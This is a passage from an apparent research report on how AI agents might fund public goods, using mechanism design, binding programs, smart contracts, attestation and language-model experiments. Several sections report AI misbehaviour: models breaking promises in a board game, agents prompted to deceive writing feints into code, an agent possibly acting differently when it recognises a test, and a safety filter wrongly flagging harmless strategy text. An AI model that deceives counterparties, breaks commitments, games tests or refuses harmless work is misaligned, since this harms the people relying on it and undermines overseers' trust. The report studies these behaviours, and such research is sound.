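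The refuser faces that choice only if nobody funds the good after the refund. Once the contract has returned the 99 units, their owners can send them directly to the fund or sign a new contract for 99, and the refuser free-rides. To keep the threat credible, the contract would have to hold the deposits until it was too late to fund the good. For a good that people can fund at any time, that means locking up the money indefinitely.

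Even a permanent lock covers only the money inside the contract. The code cannot detect a bank transfer, a gift of labour or a payment from an account that the owner did not list. A blockchain also doesn't record who owns an account, and one owner can open many.

A contract cannot check by itself that the fund has bought the good. It depends on an oracle, a service that reports facts from outside the ledger to the blockchain, and the agents must trust that oracle. The contract can enforce a promised side payment only with money it already holds, so an agent that promises to pay 0.99 if it keeps its unit must deposit at least that much in advance.

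The same technology makes it easier for an agent to refuse early. The agent can lock its unit in its own contract that never pays the fund, and the others can verify that the refusal is irreversible.

The table compares the devices in the 100-agent game, except where it mentions two players.

| Device | Who or what the agents must trust | What must be observable | Can a refuser still free-ride? |
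|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | The mediator, to follow its rule even if every client objects | Who has delegated | No, if it withholds enough gifts after a refusal. Yes, if it does its best for whoever joins |
| Side payments promised in one round | Whoever enforces the payments | All promises and actions | No, if the promises bind only when everyone else gives. With two players, full contribution may not be an equilibrium |
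| Side payments promised in stages | Whoever enforces the payments and the cap | All promises, votes and actions | No, in the equilibria that Geffner and colleagues construct |
| Agreement to share rewards | Whoever enforces the sharing | Every signatory's reward | Yes, unless the agreement is void without every signature |
| Conditional contributions | Whoever collects the messages and the money | How many agents give | Yes, unless enough of the others name numbers that a refusal would leave unmet |
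| Smart contract | The code, the blockchain and any oracle | Deposits on the blockchain | Yes, if the others can give outside the contract or after a refund |

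## When agents' valuations are private

Programs, mediators and contracts can hold agents to their promises, but they don't stop an agent with a private valuation from understating it. A second family of impossibility theorems shows how much damage this does in large groups, even when nobody can free-ride by staying out.

### Three theorems about large groups

Werner Güth and Martin Hellwig published an early result of this kind in 1986. They also described the second-best mechanism, which creates as much benefit as possible when agents can hide what they want. Rob (1989) studied a similar problem in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, where a firm must compensate residents before building a polluting plant. Kambhampati (2026) explains in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* that only the residents themselves know how much the pollution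 would hurt them, and any of them can veto the plant. Residents therefore have a reason to exaggerate the harm. Under certain conditions, the probability that the firm builds the plant approaches zero as the number of residents grows.

The best-known version is by Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, who consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Applied to a public good, their theorem covers every mechanism that meets three conditions:

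- **Truthful reporting.** No agent expects to gain by misreporting its value if the others report theirs honestly.
- **Participation.** Once an agent has learned its own value, it expects to do at least as well as it would if the project did not go ahead.
- **Balanced budget.** The agents' payments cover the cost.

The agents' values must also be independent, so that knowing one agent's value doesn't help predict another's, and the project's cost must grow in proportion to the group's size. The probability that the group funds the project then approaches zero as the group grows, even if the project is almost certainly worth more than it costs.

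The theorem does not apply if even the least interested agents value the good at more than an equal share of its cost, because the group can charge everyone that share. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, Norman (2002) proves that the impossibility holds whenever the agents' lowest possible values average less than the cost per head, and extends the result to goods that a group can buy in any quantity.

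### A good worth twice its cost

Suppose the good is worth either 0 or 1 to each of n agents, with equal probability, and costs 0.25 per agent. On average it is worth twice its cost. With 100 agents, the cost is 25, and the chance that fewer than 25 agents want the good is less than one in a million.

Let a be the probability that the group funds the good if a particular agent reports a value of 1, and b the probability if it reports 0. Then a − b is the chance that the agent's report is pivotal. An agent that gets nothing from the good will not agree to pay for it, so an agent that values the good at 1 could report 0, pay nothing and still enjoy the good with probability b. It will therefore report honestly only if its expected payment is at most a − b.

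Since only half the agents pay, the average payment per head is at most (a − b)/2. The average cost per head is 0.25 times the probability of funding. The budget therefore balances only if

probability of funding ≤ 2(a − b).

If the group funds the good whenever at least m agents report a value of 1, an agent is pivotal when exactly m − 1 of the others report 1. By the approximation used earlier for assurance contracts, this happens with probability at most about 0.8/√n. The probability of funding the good is therefore at most about 1.6/√n, which is 16% for 100 agents and 1.6% for 10,000. Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, use similar reasoning to give a short proof of Rob's result and Mailath and Postlewaite's.

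Even these figures are too optimistic for large groups. With 100 agents, reports are most often pivotal when the threshold is 50. At that threshold, the group would fund the good 54% of the time and spend an average of about 13.5 units, but collect only about 4. Balancing the budget requires a much stricter rule, under which an average of at least 62.5 of the 100 agents want the good when the group funds it. The best such rule is to fund the good whenever at least 62 agents report a value of 1, and about 71% of the time when exactly 61 do. Under this rule, the group funds the good only 1.55% of the time.

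| Number of agents | Chance that the good is worth its cost | Limit from the pivotal argument | Highest possible chance of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.5% | 49% | 49% |
| 100 | More than 99.9999% | 16% | 1.55% |
| 10,000 | Almost exactly 100% | 1.6% | Almost exactly zero |

With 10,000 agents, an average of at least 6,250 would have to want the good, which is 25 standard deviations above the expected 5,000.

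The three conditions cause this difficulty only in combination. Ledyard and Palfrey show that if agents have to take part, a group can vote on the project and then draw lots to decide who pays. In the example, the group could fund the good if at least 25 agents vote for it, and then pick 25 agents at random to pay 1 unit each. Voting honestly is best for every agent, since each pays an average of 0.25 if the vote passes, but agents that don't want the good lose by taking part. If the budget doesn't have to balance, an outside sponsor can pay, but it would have to cover almost all of the 25 units, because under the efficient rule an agent's report changes the decision less than once in a million times.

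### Why threats do not help

Programs escape Saijo and Yamato's theorem by committing to withhold their gifts after a refusal. In Mailath and Postlewaite's setting, a refusal already stops the project, so programs have nothing left to withhold. In the example, an agent that refuses gets 0, because it would not spend 25 units on something worth 1 to it. Even if every threat described in earlier sections works perfectly, it can only ensure that a refusal stops the project, which Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem already assumes.

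Programs cannot solve the problem by punishing low reports either, because a report of 0 is true for about half the agents. If the programs cancelled the project unless all 100 agents reported a value of 1, the group would fund it about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

### Goods whose cost does not grow

Whether a large group can fund the good depends heavily on how quickly the cost grows with the number of agents, n. In the example, the most the group can collect on average is about 0.4√n, or 4 units from 100 agents and 40 from 10,000. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, prove that this square-root pattern is general. If the cost grows faster than √n, the probability of funding goes to zero as the group grows, under any mechanism that meets their versions of the three conditions. For costs that grow more slowly, they construct mechanisms that are almost fully efficient in large groups.

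Some goods cost the same however many people use them. If the good in the example cost 1 unit in total, 10,000 agents could fund it about 99.7% of the time. Each agent would have only a tiny chance of being pivotal, but would also have to pay only a tiny amount. The theorem is therefore a bigger obstacle for projects whose cost grows with the population, such as flood defences for an expanding city, than for a single piece of open-source software.

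### Correlated values and early agreements

The result also requires agents' values to be independent. If they are correlated, a mechanism can combine each report with a bet on what the others will report, with the odds set so that an honest agent breaks even and one that lies loses money. Xi and Xie cite a 2008 result by Grigory Kosenok and Sergei Severinov showing that this approach can make public goods funding efficient if the designer knows exactly how the values are related. But *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) notes that such mechanisms are generally fragile because they depend on this exact knowledge.

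Agents can also agree before they learn their values. In the example, each would expect a benefit of 0.50 from a good that costs it 0.25, so all would accept a contract that always funds the good and splits the cost equally. The contract must bind agents that later discover they don't want the good. Programs can prevent free-riding by cancelling the project if anyone refuses to sign. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, find a similar advantage in markets. Efficient trade normally requires an outside subsidy when buyers' and sellers' values are private, but it can sometimes run without a deficit if traders commit before learning their values. Agreeing early may suit goods that nobody has invented yet, but for most existing goods, an agent's owner knows roughly what they are worth before sending the agent to negotiate.

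### A vote as the fallback

The participation condition compares a mechanism with having no public good. Grüner's *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy* instead assumes that if someone vetoes the mechanism, the group takes a majority vote and divides the cost equally. Efficient mechanisms that everyone accepts may then exist, because agents with little interest in the good would pay more under majority rule.

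For example, suppose three agents value a project at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it costs 0.6. Under majority rule, they fund it if at least two of them vote for it, and each pays 0.20. An agent that doesn't want the project expects to lose 0.05, because there is a one in four chance that both the others vote for the project. It will therefore accept a mechanism that costs it 0.05 on average.

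An efficient mechanism funds the project whenever at least one agent wants it. It can charge an average of 0.05 to agents that report 0 and 0.30 to agents that report 1, which exactly covers the project's cost on average. An agent that wants the project gets 0.70 by reporting honestly and could not get more by lying. Under majority rule, that agent would get 0.60, and the group would fund the project 50% of the time instead of 87.5%. If a veto meant no project at all, agents that didn't want it would pay nothing, and the payments could not cover the cost.

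Grüner's fallback, majority rule, doesn't solve the funding problem in the 100-agent example. Under majority rule, an agent that doesn't want the good expects to lose about 0.105, so it will accept an average charge of no more than that. Agents that do want the good can't be charged noticeably more, because their reports almost never change the outcome. An efficient mechanism could therefore collect only about 10.5 of the 25 units it needs. The fallback is also compulsory, since agents that lose the vote have to pay.

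### Honesty whatever the others report

Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem requires only that honesty be an agent's best choice on average, when it doesn't know what the others will report. Agents that can read one another's programs may know more. If an agent learns that 70 others have reported a value of 1 and the threshold is 62, it can report 0 without changing whether the good is funded. A mechanism for such agents may have to be strategy-proof, meaning that honesty is an agent's best choice whatever the others report.

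*Mechanism Design for Public Projects via Neural Networks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) restates Shinji Ohseto's result that, among strategy-proof mechanisms, the designer can do no better than a unanimous mechanism. A unanimous mechanism fixes each agent's share of the cost in advance and builds the project only if every agent's valuation is at least its share. The result assumes that no agent can lose by taking part, that the payments exactly equal the cost, and that both building and not building are possible outcomes.

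Wang and colleagues consider a project that costs 1 in total, where each agent's value for it is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If n agents split the cost equally, each accepts its share with probability (n − 1)/n. As the group grows, the probability that all accept approaches 1/e, or about 37%. In a large group, the total value would be many times the cost, but a single agent who values the project at less than its share can stop it. In the earlier example, where the good costs 25 units, a mechanism that requires unanimous agreement does best if it asks 25 agents to pay 1 unit each. It then funds the good only when all 25 value it, which happens about once in 34 million attempts.

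Xi and Xie's mechanisms are also strategy-proof, yet they become almost fully efficient when costs grow slowly. They achieve this by balancing the budget only on average, so they need a reserve for when payments fall short. Norman notes that balancing the budget every time is no harder than balancing it on average if honesty only has to be best on average. Agents that can see one another's reports lose this easier way to keep a scheme solvent, because honesty has to be best for them whatever the others report.

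Kambhampati finds severe inefficiency in a strategy-proof model where a profit-maximising firm supplies the good and guards against the worst combinations of values. With 100 agents, values of 0 or 1 and a cost of 0.25 per agent, the chance of funding under Kambhampati's formula is at most about 6%, even if 90 agents want the good.

### Disclosing a value only to agents that disclose theirs

Instead of giving agents a reason to report honestly, a scheme can let them prove their values. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the commitment devices that Kalai and colleagues introduced. After learning its own value, each agent chooses a device that controls both what it does and whom it tells. The devices in their main proof work as follows:

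1. Each device discloses its owner's value to every agent that has chosen the agreed device, and to nobody else.
2. If all the agents have chosen the agreed device, each takes the agreed action for the values they have disclosed.
3. If one agent has chosen a different device, the others use what they know about one another to punish it, without disclosing their values to it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these devices. An outcome is possible in equilibrium exactly when the agents can reach it together and each agent, whatever its valuation, expects to get at least as much as it would if the others punished it as harshly as they could. This includes outcomes in which agents would want to lie about their valuations if they could, because the devices respond to proven valuations instead of reports.

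In the example with 100 agents and a cost of 25, the agreed device could split the cost equally among the agents that value the good. If 50 agents do, each of them pays 0.50 and gains 0.50, and the others pay nothing. If any agent withholds its value, nobody gives, and that agent gets 0. The group then funds the good whenever it is worth its cost, which is more than 99.9999% of the time instead of 1.55%.

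DiGiovanni and Clifton compare their result with two earlier ones. In 2013 Françoise Forges proved a folk theorem for agents that have private information and can commit, but cannot prove what they know. Every outcome must then give agents a reason to report honestly, so the limit of 1.55% would still apply to the example. In 2012 Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes studied devices that can disclose private information and punish agents that don't. These devices disclose unconditionally, so an agent that deviates learns what its punishers know and may be able to exploit it. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, this allows fewer outcomes than either Forges's devices or their own.

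The example of two countries on the verge of war illustrates the value of conditional disclosure. The second country could avoid the war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack, so it refuses the inspection and war follows. With a conditional device, the second country can admit the inspectors only if the first has committed not to exploit what they find.

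This protection matters less in a simple funding game, where agents punish by giving nothing and knowing the others' values does not help an agent avoid the punishment. It could matter if the information has other uses. For example, a company that reveals how much it would gain from a shared road may also be telling its suppliers how much they can charge.

### From devices to programs

Devices that recognise only the agreed device have the same weakness as exact-copy programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that simulates the others, based on Oesterheld's program for games without private information. It usually checks whether the other programs disclose their owners' values and then whether they take the agreed action, and punishes them if they fail either check. As in Oesterheld's program, it cuts these checks short with a small probability ε so that the simulations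 end. A shared random signal ensures that they also end in larger groups.

The shortcut leaves the programs slightly open to exploitation. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a deviating agent can gain at most

ū × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1],

where ū is the highest payoff any player can get in the game. If ε is 0.01, this is about 2% of ū. The agents must also agree in advance on a division of the cost, share a trustworthy source of randomness, and have programs that bind them. Above all, an agent must be unable to disclose a false value. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged that neither human institutions nor AI systems at the time had the transparency and commitment abilities that the theorem assumes.

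An agent that shares its code may also reveal its owner's private information before the other side has disclosed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping this information in a separate module. Alternatively, agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect one another's full code and report only permitted results. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

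### Proving that a good is worth little

In a funding scheme, agents that do not value the good most need proof, because they are asking to pay nothing. The group could treat any agent that offers no proof as if it valued the good. Agents that don't value it would then want to prove this, and the group could infer that the silent agents do value it. This fails if some agents that don't value the good have no way to prove it. Demanding payment from them would make them refuse and stop the project, but excusing them would give everyone else a reason to stay silent.

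Values are easiest to verify when they follow from facts outside the agent. A surveyor can check whether a house stands on land that a dike would protect, and a meter can record how much power a device receives. How much someone values a moral public good, such as the relief of distant poverty, can't be measured this way. Past donations may show that someone cares about a cause, but a lack of donations doesn't show indifference, since the person may have been waiting for others to pay. If people are charged more later because they donate now, those who care have a reason to stop donating.

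An AI agent's code might include an explicit number for what the good is worth, which others could read. But an owner that values the good at 1 can enter 0, or build an agent with no interest in the good. To verify the owner's value, the others would need evidence about the owner, such as property records or binding instructions written before anyone proposed the scheme. If the agent acts on its own behalf, the others would need to know its own values, but they can't read these from a single line of code in a large neural network. They would have to infer them from its internal workings or its behaviour, and an agent that recognised the test could behave as if it didn't care about the good.

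Imperfect evidence can be enough to deter lying. In the 100-agent example, suppose a test sometimes catches agents that value the good but claim they don't, and binding programs cancel the project if it catches anyone. An agent that values the good expects a payoff of about 0.50 if it is honest. If it lies, it gets 1 when the test misses the lie and 0 otherwise. So a test that catches at least half of all lies deters them.

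False alarms do more damage. About 50 agents honestly report that they don't want the good, and if the test has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each of them, the programs will cancel the project about 39% of the time. The group would still fund it about 61% of the time, far more often than the 1.55% it could reach without a test. But with 10,000 agents and the same error rate, about 50 honest agents would fail the test each time, and the project would almost never go ahead. A large group would need either a far more accurate test or a milder response when an agent fails.

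## What AI agents can verify about each other and how they behave in trials

An owner can hide facts about their program as well as how much they value the good. Programs deter free-riding only if the other agents can tell what each program will do and the program shown to them is the one that controls the money.

### Source code and neural networks

A program that gives its unit if 99 other programs do the same takes only a few lines, and a careful reader can work out what it will do in every case. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, set by training. Its owner could publish all of them without telling other agents anything they could use. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. Very different weights can produce the same behaviour, so comparing two sets of weights reveals little.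 A network that received another network's weights as input would also need an impractical amount of computation and have no clear way to interpret them.

Source code also has limits as evidence of how an agent will behave. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular program, and owners who want others to trust their agents can write programs that are easy to analyse.

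Lin and colleagues propose having a language model study the game and write a program that makes the decision. The other agents have to understand only the program, and they can use their own language models to interpret it. In the 100-agent game, an unreadable network could take part by handing its unit to a ten-line program, but the others would need to know that this program really controls the unit.

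### Showing that the published program is the one that runs

An owner could publish a program that gives and run a different one that keeps its unit. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes hardware that can expose this trick, called a trusted execution environment. It is a protected part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the computer and its operator. Through remote attestation, the processor can prove to outsiders which code it is running there. The outsiders compare a short fingerprint of that code, called a hash, with the hash of the published program.

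The same method works for neural networks, because a user can check the fingerprint of a model's weights. Schlegel and Sun report that this protection slows computation by no more than 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips. A matching fingerprint shows that a network is identical to one that somebody has already tested, so those test results apply to it too, although the fingerprint itself doesn't reveal what the network will do.

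Attestation also does not cover what happens outside the protected environment. If the owner can still move the money by other means, which program is running makes no difference. One remedy would be to generate the only key to the agent's account inside the environment. An owner who switched the machine off to avoid paying would then lose access to the money too.

The hardware is not perfectly secure. Researchers have extracted information from such environments by timing the processor's memory cache, by exploiting work the processor starts before it is clear whether the result will be needed, and by watching which parts of memory it uses. An attacker who obtained the processor's secret signing key this way could forge an attestation. This may not be worth the effort for a gift of 1 unit, but the incentive grows with the sum at stake.

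Schlegel and Sun focus mainly on a different commitment, the promise to forget. A buyer of secret information wants to inspect it before paying, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. The seller can safely show it if the buyer's agent inspects it inside a protected environment that deletes everything unless the buyer pays. A funding scheme could use the same technique for private valuations. A company could disclose how much it would gain from a shared road, knowing that the other agents would forget the figure if negotiations failed. This protects honest agents from exploitation, but it doesn't stop a dishonest one from disclosing a false figure.

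### How much transparency is enough

Agents will often have only partial information about one another. An agent might be able to question another agent but not see its weights, or might know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a signal about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The signal narrows down which program the opponent might be, and the program receiving it acts on the probabilities of the remaining candidates.

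Duclaux and colleagues' main theorem concerns deviations that the other player cannot detect. Suppose an owner can always replace a cooperative program with one that defects but sends the same signal. The other program responds to both in the same way, so the owner gains by switching. They prove that if both players can make such a switch for any program and any action, the pure-strategy equilibria produce the same outcomes as those of the original game. A signal can therefore reveal a great deal about how an agent works and still fail to support cooperation, if it doesn't reveal whether the agent will cooperate.

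Relying on tests is a problem because an owner may be able to build an agent that behaves differently on every input the testers did not try.

Duclaux and colleagues also calculated how much transparency cooperation needs in a two-player prisoner's dilemma with eight possible programs. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Each program cooperated only if it was sufficiently probable that its opponent was a program it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 50%, full cooperation became an equilibrium once signals about behaviour removed 14% of the uncertainty, or signals about code removed 7%. When it was 80%, behavioural signals had to remove 48%, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

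They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. All populations at or above the threshold, and none below it, ended in full cooperation. This bears on the objection to program equilibrium that agents may settle on a bad equilibrium when a good one exists. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium even with full transparency, but no simulated population ended there.

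However, eight programs are a small sample, and the results depend on which programs are included. Adding two more to the library lowered the share of populations that reached full cooperation under full transparency from 100% to 97.5%. Some outcomes also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem concerning the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supports cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

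A similar calculation for the 100-agent game shows that detection can be quite unreliable and still deter free-riding. Suppose the other 99 agents notice a refusal with probability q, and all keep their units if they do. A refuser then expects

5.95 − 4.95q,

which is less than 5 if q is above about 19%. Milder threats require better detection. If the others notice only half of all refusals, they have to withhold 38 gifts each time instead of 19 to remove the gain from refusing. False alarms then cost twice as much too.

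### Language models as readers of code

In an open tournament in 2013, entrants submitted programs that received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026). Language models have made such analysis much more practical.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested twelve models on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Replacing all the names in the code with meaningless strings lowered its accuracy only to 84%, so it was not relying only on descriptive names. Reasoning step by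 step helped weaker models a lot, raising Mistral Small's accuracy from 40% to 80%. All the models found it harder to predict programs that acted partly at random.

An accuracy of 88% might be good enough for two players, but not for a large group that requires unanimity. If an agent in the 100-agent game read the other 99 programs with that accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all of them right about three times in a million. To get them all right nine times out of ten, it would need an accuracy of about 99.9%. Newer models should read code better than these, and programs written to be clear should be easier to read than a mix of old tournament entries. A rule that tolerates a few apparent refusals would reduce the accuracy needed.

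Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other. In each match, the two agents wrote new programs ten times, and each time the programs played ten rounds. Before rewriting, an agent could read its opponent's previous program and see how the match had gone. The researchers ran ten matches per pairing in each of two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players on a grid gain a point for every coin they collect, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

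Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to write feints into their code, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents often included countermeasures in their programs and copied their opponents' behaviour more than the other agents did.

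This is mildly encouraging for program equilibrium, since misleading code brought little profit. But a victim could rewrite its program for the next stage, which it couldn't do after being deceived in a funding scheme that runs only once. The same model also wrote the programs on both sides, and a stronger model might have fooled a weaker one.

Lin and colleagues used language models to adapt one program to another. They give a model an opponent's source code and ask it to write the best reply. The model then revises its program using the payoffs it earned and tests of whether the code runs. They report that this works in standard coordination games and in a foraging task on a grid, where players mostly want the same thing. In a funding game, however, a model that is good at finding best replies will free-ride on any program that always gives. Models that are better at reading code therefore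 help to fund a public good only if the programs they read give conditionally.

### Strategies written in plain language

In Glass's game, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or takes everything. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. A player who receives v units gets a payoff of ln(1 + v), so splitting the units lowers the dictator's payoff by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43.

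Nine strategies played every possible pairing, including against themselves. Among them were these five:

| Strategy | Rule for the dictator | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if and only if the recipient would share with this strategy | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share unconditionally | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
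| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

When Mirror meets itself, its rule is consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. Proof-based programs resolve this circularity with Löb's theorem. Here the judge chose to share, though nothing in the documents required it, so participants have to trust the judge's inclinations. Glass checked whether the results depended on the judge by repeating the 81 decisions with two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78. In eight of the decisions, Fable 5's safety filters flagged harmless strategy text as a cybersecurity threat, and another model had to take over. In a real scheme, such an error could make a willing contributor look unreadable.

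The tournament also showed that strategies can conflict over how to treat unconditional sharers. The coalition takes from them because they make selfishness profitable. Chivalry defends them by taking from anyone who would exploit them, so the two strategies punish each other. When Glass simulated strong selection from random starting populations, the coalition survived and unconditional sharers almost died out in about 80% of runs. In the other runs, both Chivalry and the unconditional sharers survived.

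In the 100-agent funding game, an agent gains by refusing to give unless the others can respond by withholding at least 19 gifts. If more than 80 of the other 99 agents always give, fewer than 19 can withhold, so each agent's best choice is to keep its unit.

The dictators in Glass's tournament can refuse to share with a selfish player while continuing to share with everyone else. In a public goods game, an agent that punishes a free-rider also hurts those who paid, so conditional strategies may do less well there.

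### Six models and a three-player public good

In the broadest of these comparisons, Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models on a public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma, a pricing game in which two sellers undercut each other, and a trust game between an investor and a partner. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The researchers tried every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They gave the actions neutral labels so that the models would not simply recall a familiar game, and told each model to maximise its own points.

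In the public goods game, each of three players starts with 1 unit, and every unit given returns 0.5 to each player. Each player gets 1.5 if everyone gives and 1 if nobody does. A lone free-rider gets 2, while the two who gave get 1 each.

Without any mechanism, the five newer models almost always kept their units, whether or not they reasoned first, and each averaged between 1.03 and 1.04 points. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, gave about 20% of the time and averaged 0.93. These low rates of giving are close to what theory predicts for self-interested agents. By contrast, the students in the experiments described at the start of this report typically give about half of the optimal amount.

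The researchers then added mechanisms to the game:

- **Repetition.** The same players face an 80% chance of another round after each one, and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners each round and see how those partners have acted recently. A fuller version also shows how the partners' earlier partners had acted.
- **Mediator.** Each player proposes a rule that depends on how many players delegate. The players vote on the proposals, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winner.
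- **Contract.** Players propose payments that reward or penalise each action, and vote on them. The winning contract takes effect only if all of them sign.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means nobody cooperated and 100% means everyone did. The last column gives the average payoff in the public goods game after a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that earned more.

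| Mechanism | Average payoff, public goods game | Share of possible gain, public goods game | Share of possible gain, prisoner's dilemma | Public goods payoff after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.017 | 3% | 10% | 1.000 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 1.051 | 10% | 36% | – |
| Reputation | 1.086 | 17% | 41% | – |
| Repetition | 1.166 | 33% | 77% | 1.497 |
| Mediator | 1.237 | 47% | 83% | 1.500 |
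| Contract | 1.438 | 88% | 84% | 1.498 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can each support full cooperation in equilibrium in these games. The large differences between these mechanisms therefore come from how well the models found and played the cooperative equilibrium. Contracts made this easiest. Suppose a contract pays each giver 1 point, half from each of the other two players. Keeping a unit gains 0.5 but forfeits that point, so giving is better for a player no matter what the others do. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts that the models proposed made giving at least as good as keeping in every case.

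A mediator is harder for agents to use, because each has to understand why delegating is safe. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and averaged 1.06 and 1.16 points in the public goods game, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini averaged 1.33. Some of the rules proposed for mediators were also poor. Delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80–89% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but much less often in the public goods game, mainly because of proposals by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

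Contracts also had a drawback, since one that raises the group's total can still leave a signatory worse off than if it had stayed out. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.85 points, less than it could have secured by refusing to sign and keeping its unit. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, and both figures varied widely between runs. The payments cancel out when all three players take the same action, so the gap between the two models must have come from games where some players gave and others didn't. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

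The models also used reputations badly. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Giving them more information about earlier partners made matters worse. A record of past behaviour is also a form of transparency, but here it helped much less than an enforceable promise.

The last column of the table shows the most favourable result. Without a mechanism, the switching drove out the only model that sometimes gave. With a mediator, a contract or repetition, it raised payoffs almost to the maximum, because the models that cooperated successfully also earned the most. If users choose agents by their results, the weak performance of GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B may be temporary.

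### Contracts that code enforces and contracts that a judge reads

Tewolde and colleagues' contracts were lists of payments, which a computer can apply without interpretation. People more often write agreements in ordinary language and leave disputes to a judge. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a two-player board game.

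The board has 16 squares, most of them red or blue, and a player pays a chip of the matching colour to enter one. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left, and a player who doesn't reach it scores nothing. Players can promise to pay for some of each other's moves, but they can break these promises.

Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. The models broke their promises 32% of the time on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another language model turned their agreement into a list of squares and payments, which both players had to approve. The game then made the payments automatically. In the other version, a judge model reread the whole negotiation whenever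 a player moved and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

On the boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in the following proportions of games:

| Type of agreement | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Contract that code enforced | 79% |
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract that a judge interpreted | 46% |

The plain-language contracts covered about as many squares as the others, roughly 2.6 per game. But the players needed four chips from each other in total, so they usually had to make further trades during the game. Those with plain-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many trades as those with coded contracts. When they turned down a trade, 94% of the time they reasoned that the contract made it unnecessary, compared with 74% for players with coded contracts. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models relied too heavily on incomplete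 agreements. Players did worse with a vague promise than with none because they stopped looking for other ways to cooperate.

On some boards, only the red player could reach the goal alone. Coded contracts raised the blue player's average score by 68% on these boards but made no significant difference to the red player's. Yet the models signed an average of 86% of the contracts they negotiated. An agent that looked after its owner's interests more carefully would have demanded something in return for its help or declined to sign. The models' willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that voluntary participation is easy to achieve, since more skilful negotiators might participate less.

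### Small groups and low stakes

No trial with a temptation to free-ride had more than three players in a game. Two results in Tewolde and colleagues' table suggest that group size could matter. The share of the possible gain achieved fell from 83% with two players to 47% with three when mediators were used, and from 77% to 33% when the game was repeated. But the games also differ in other ways, and contracts did slightly better with three players, so this is not a clean test of group size.

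Threats are also unusually easy to carry out in a group of three. If one player refuses to contribute, the other two get 1 each whether they give or keep their units. They lose nothing by withholding their gifts, so they need no binding commitment to carry out that threat. In the 100-agent game, the other 99 would lose a lot by carrying out the harshest threat. The main reason for using transparent programs is to make such a threat credible, and that need never arose in the trial.

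The models could stay out of agreements, but they had little opportunity to profit from doing so. Tewolde and colleagues' contracts took effect only if all the players signed, so a player that declined could not benefit from a contract among the others. Wyse and colleagues' game had only two players, so if one stayed out, the other had nobody to form an agreement with. Mediators could act for two players while the third stayed out, but those two gained nothing from each other's gifts, so they had no reason to want this arrangement.

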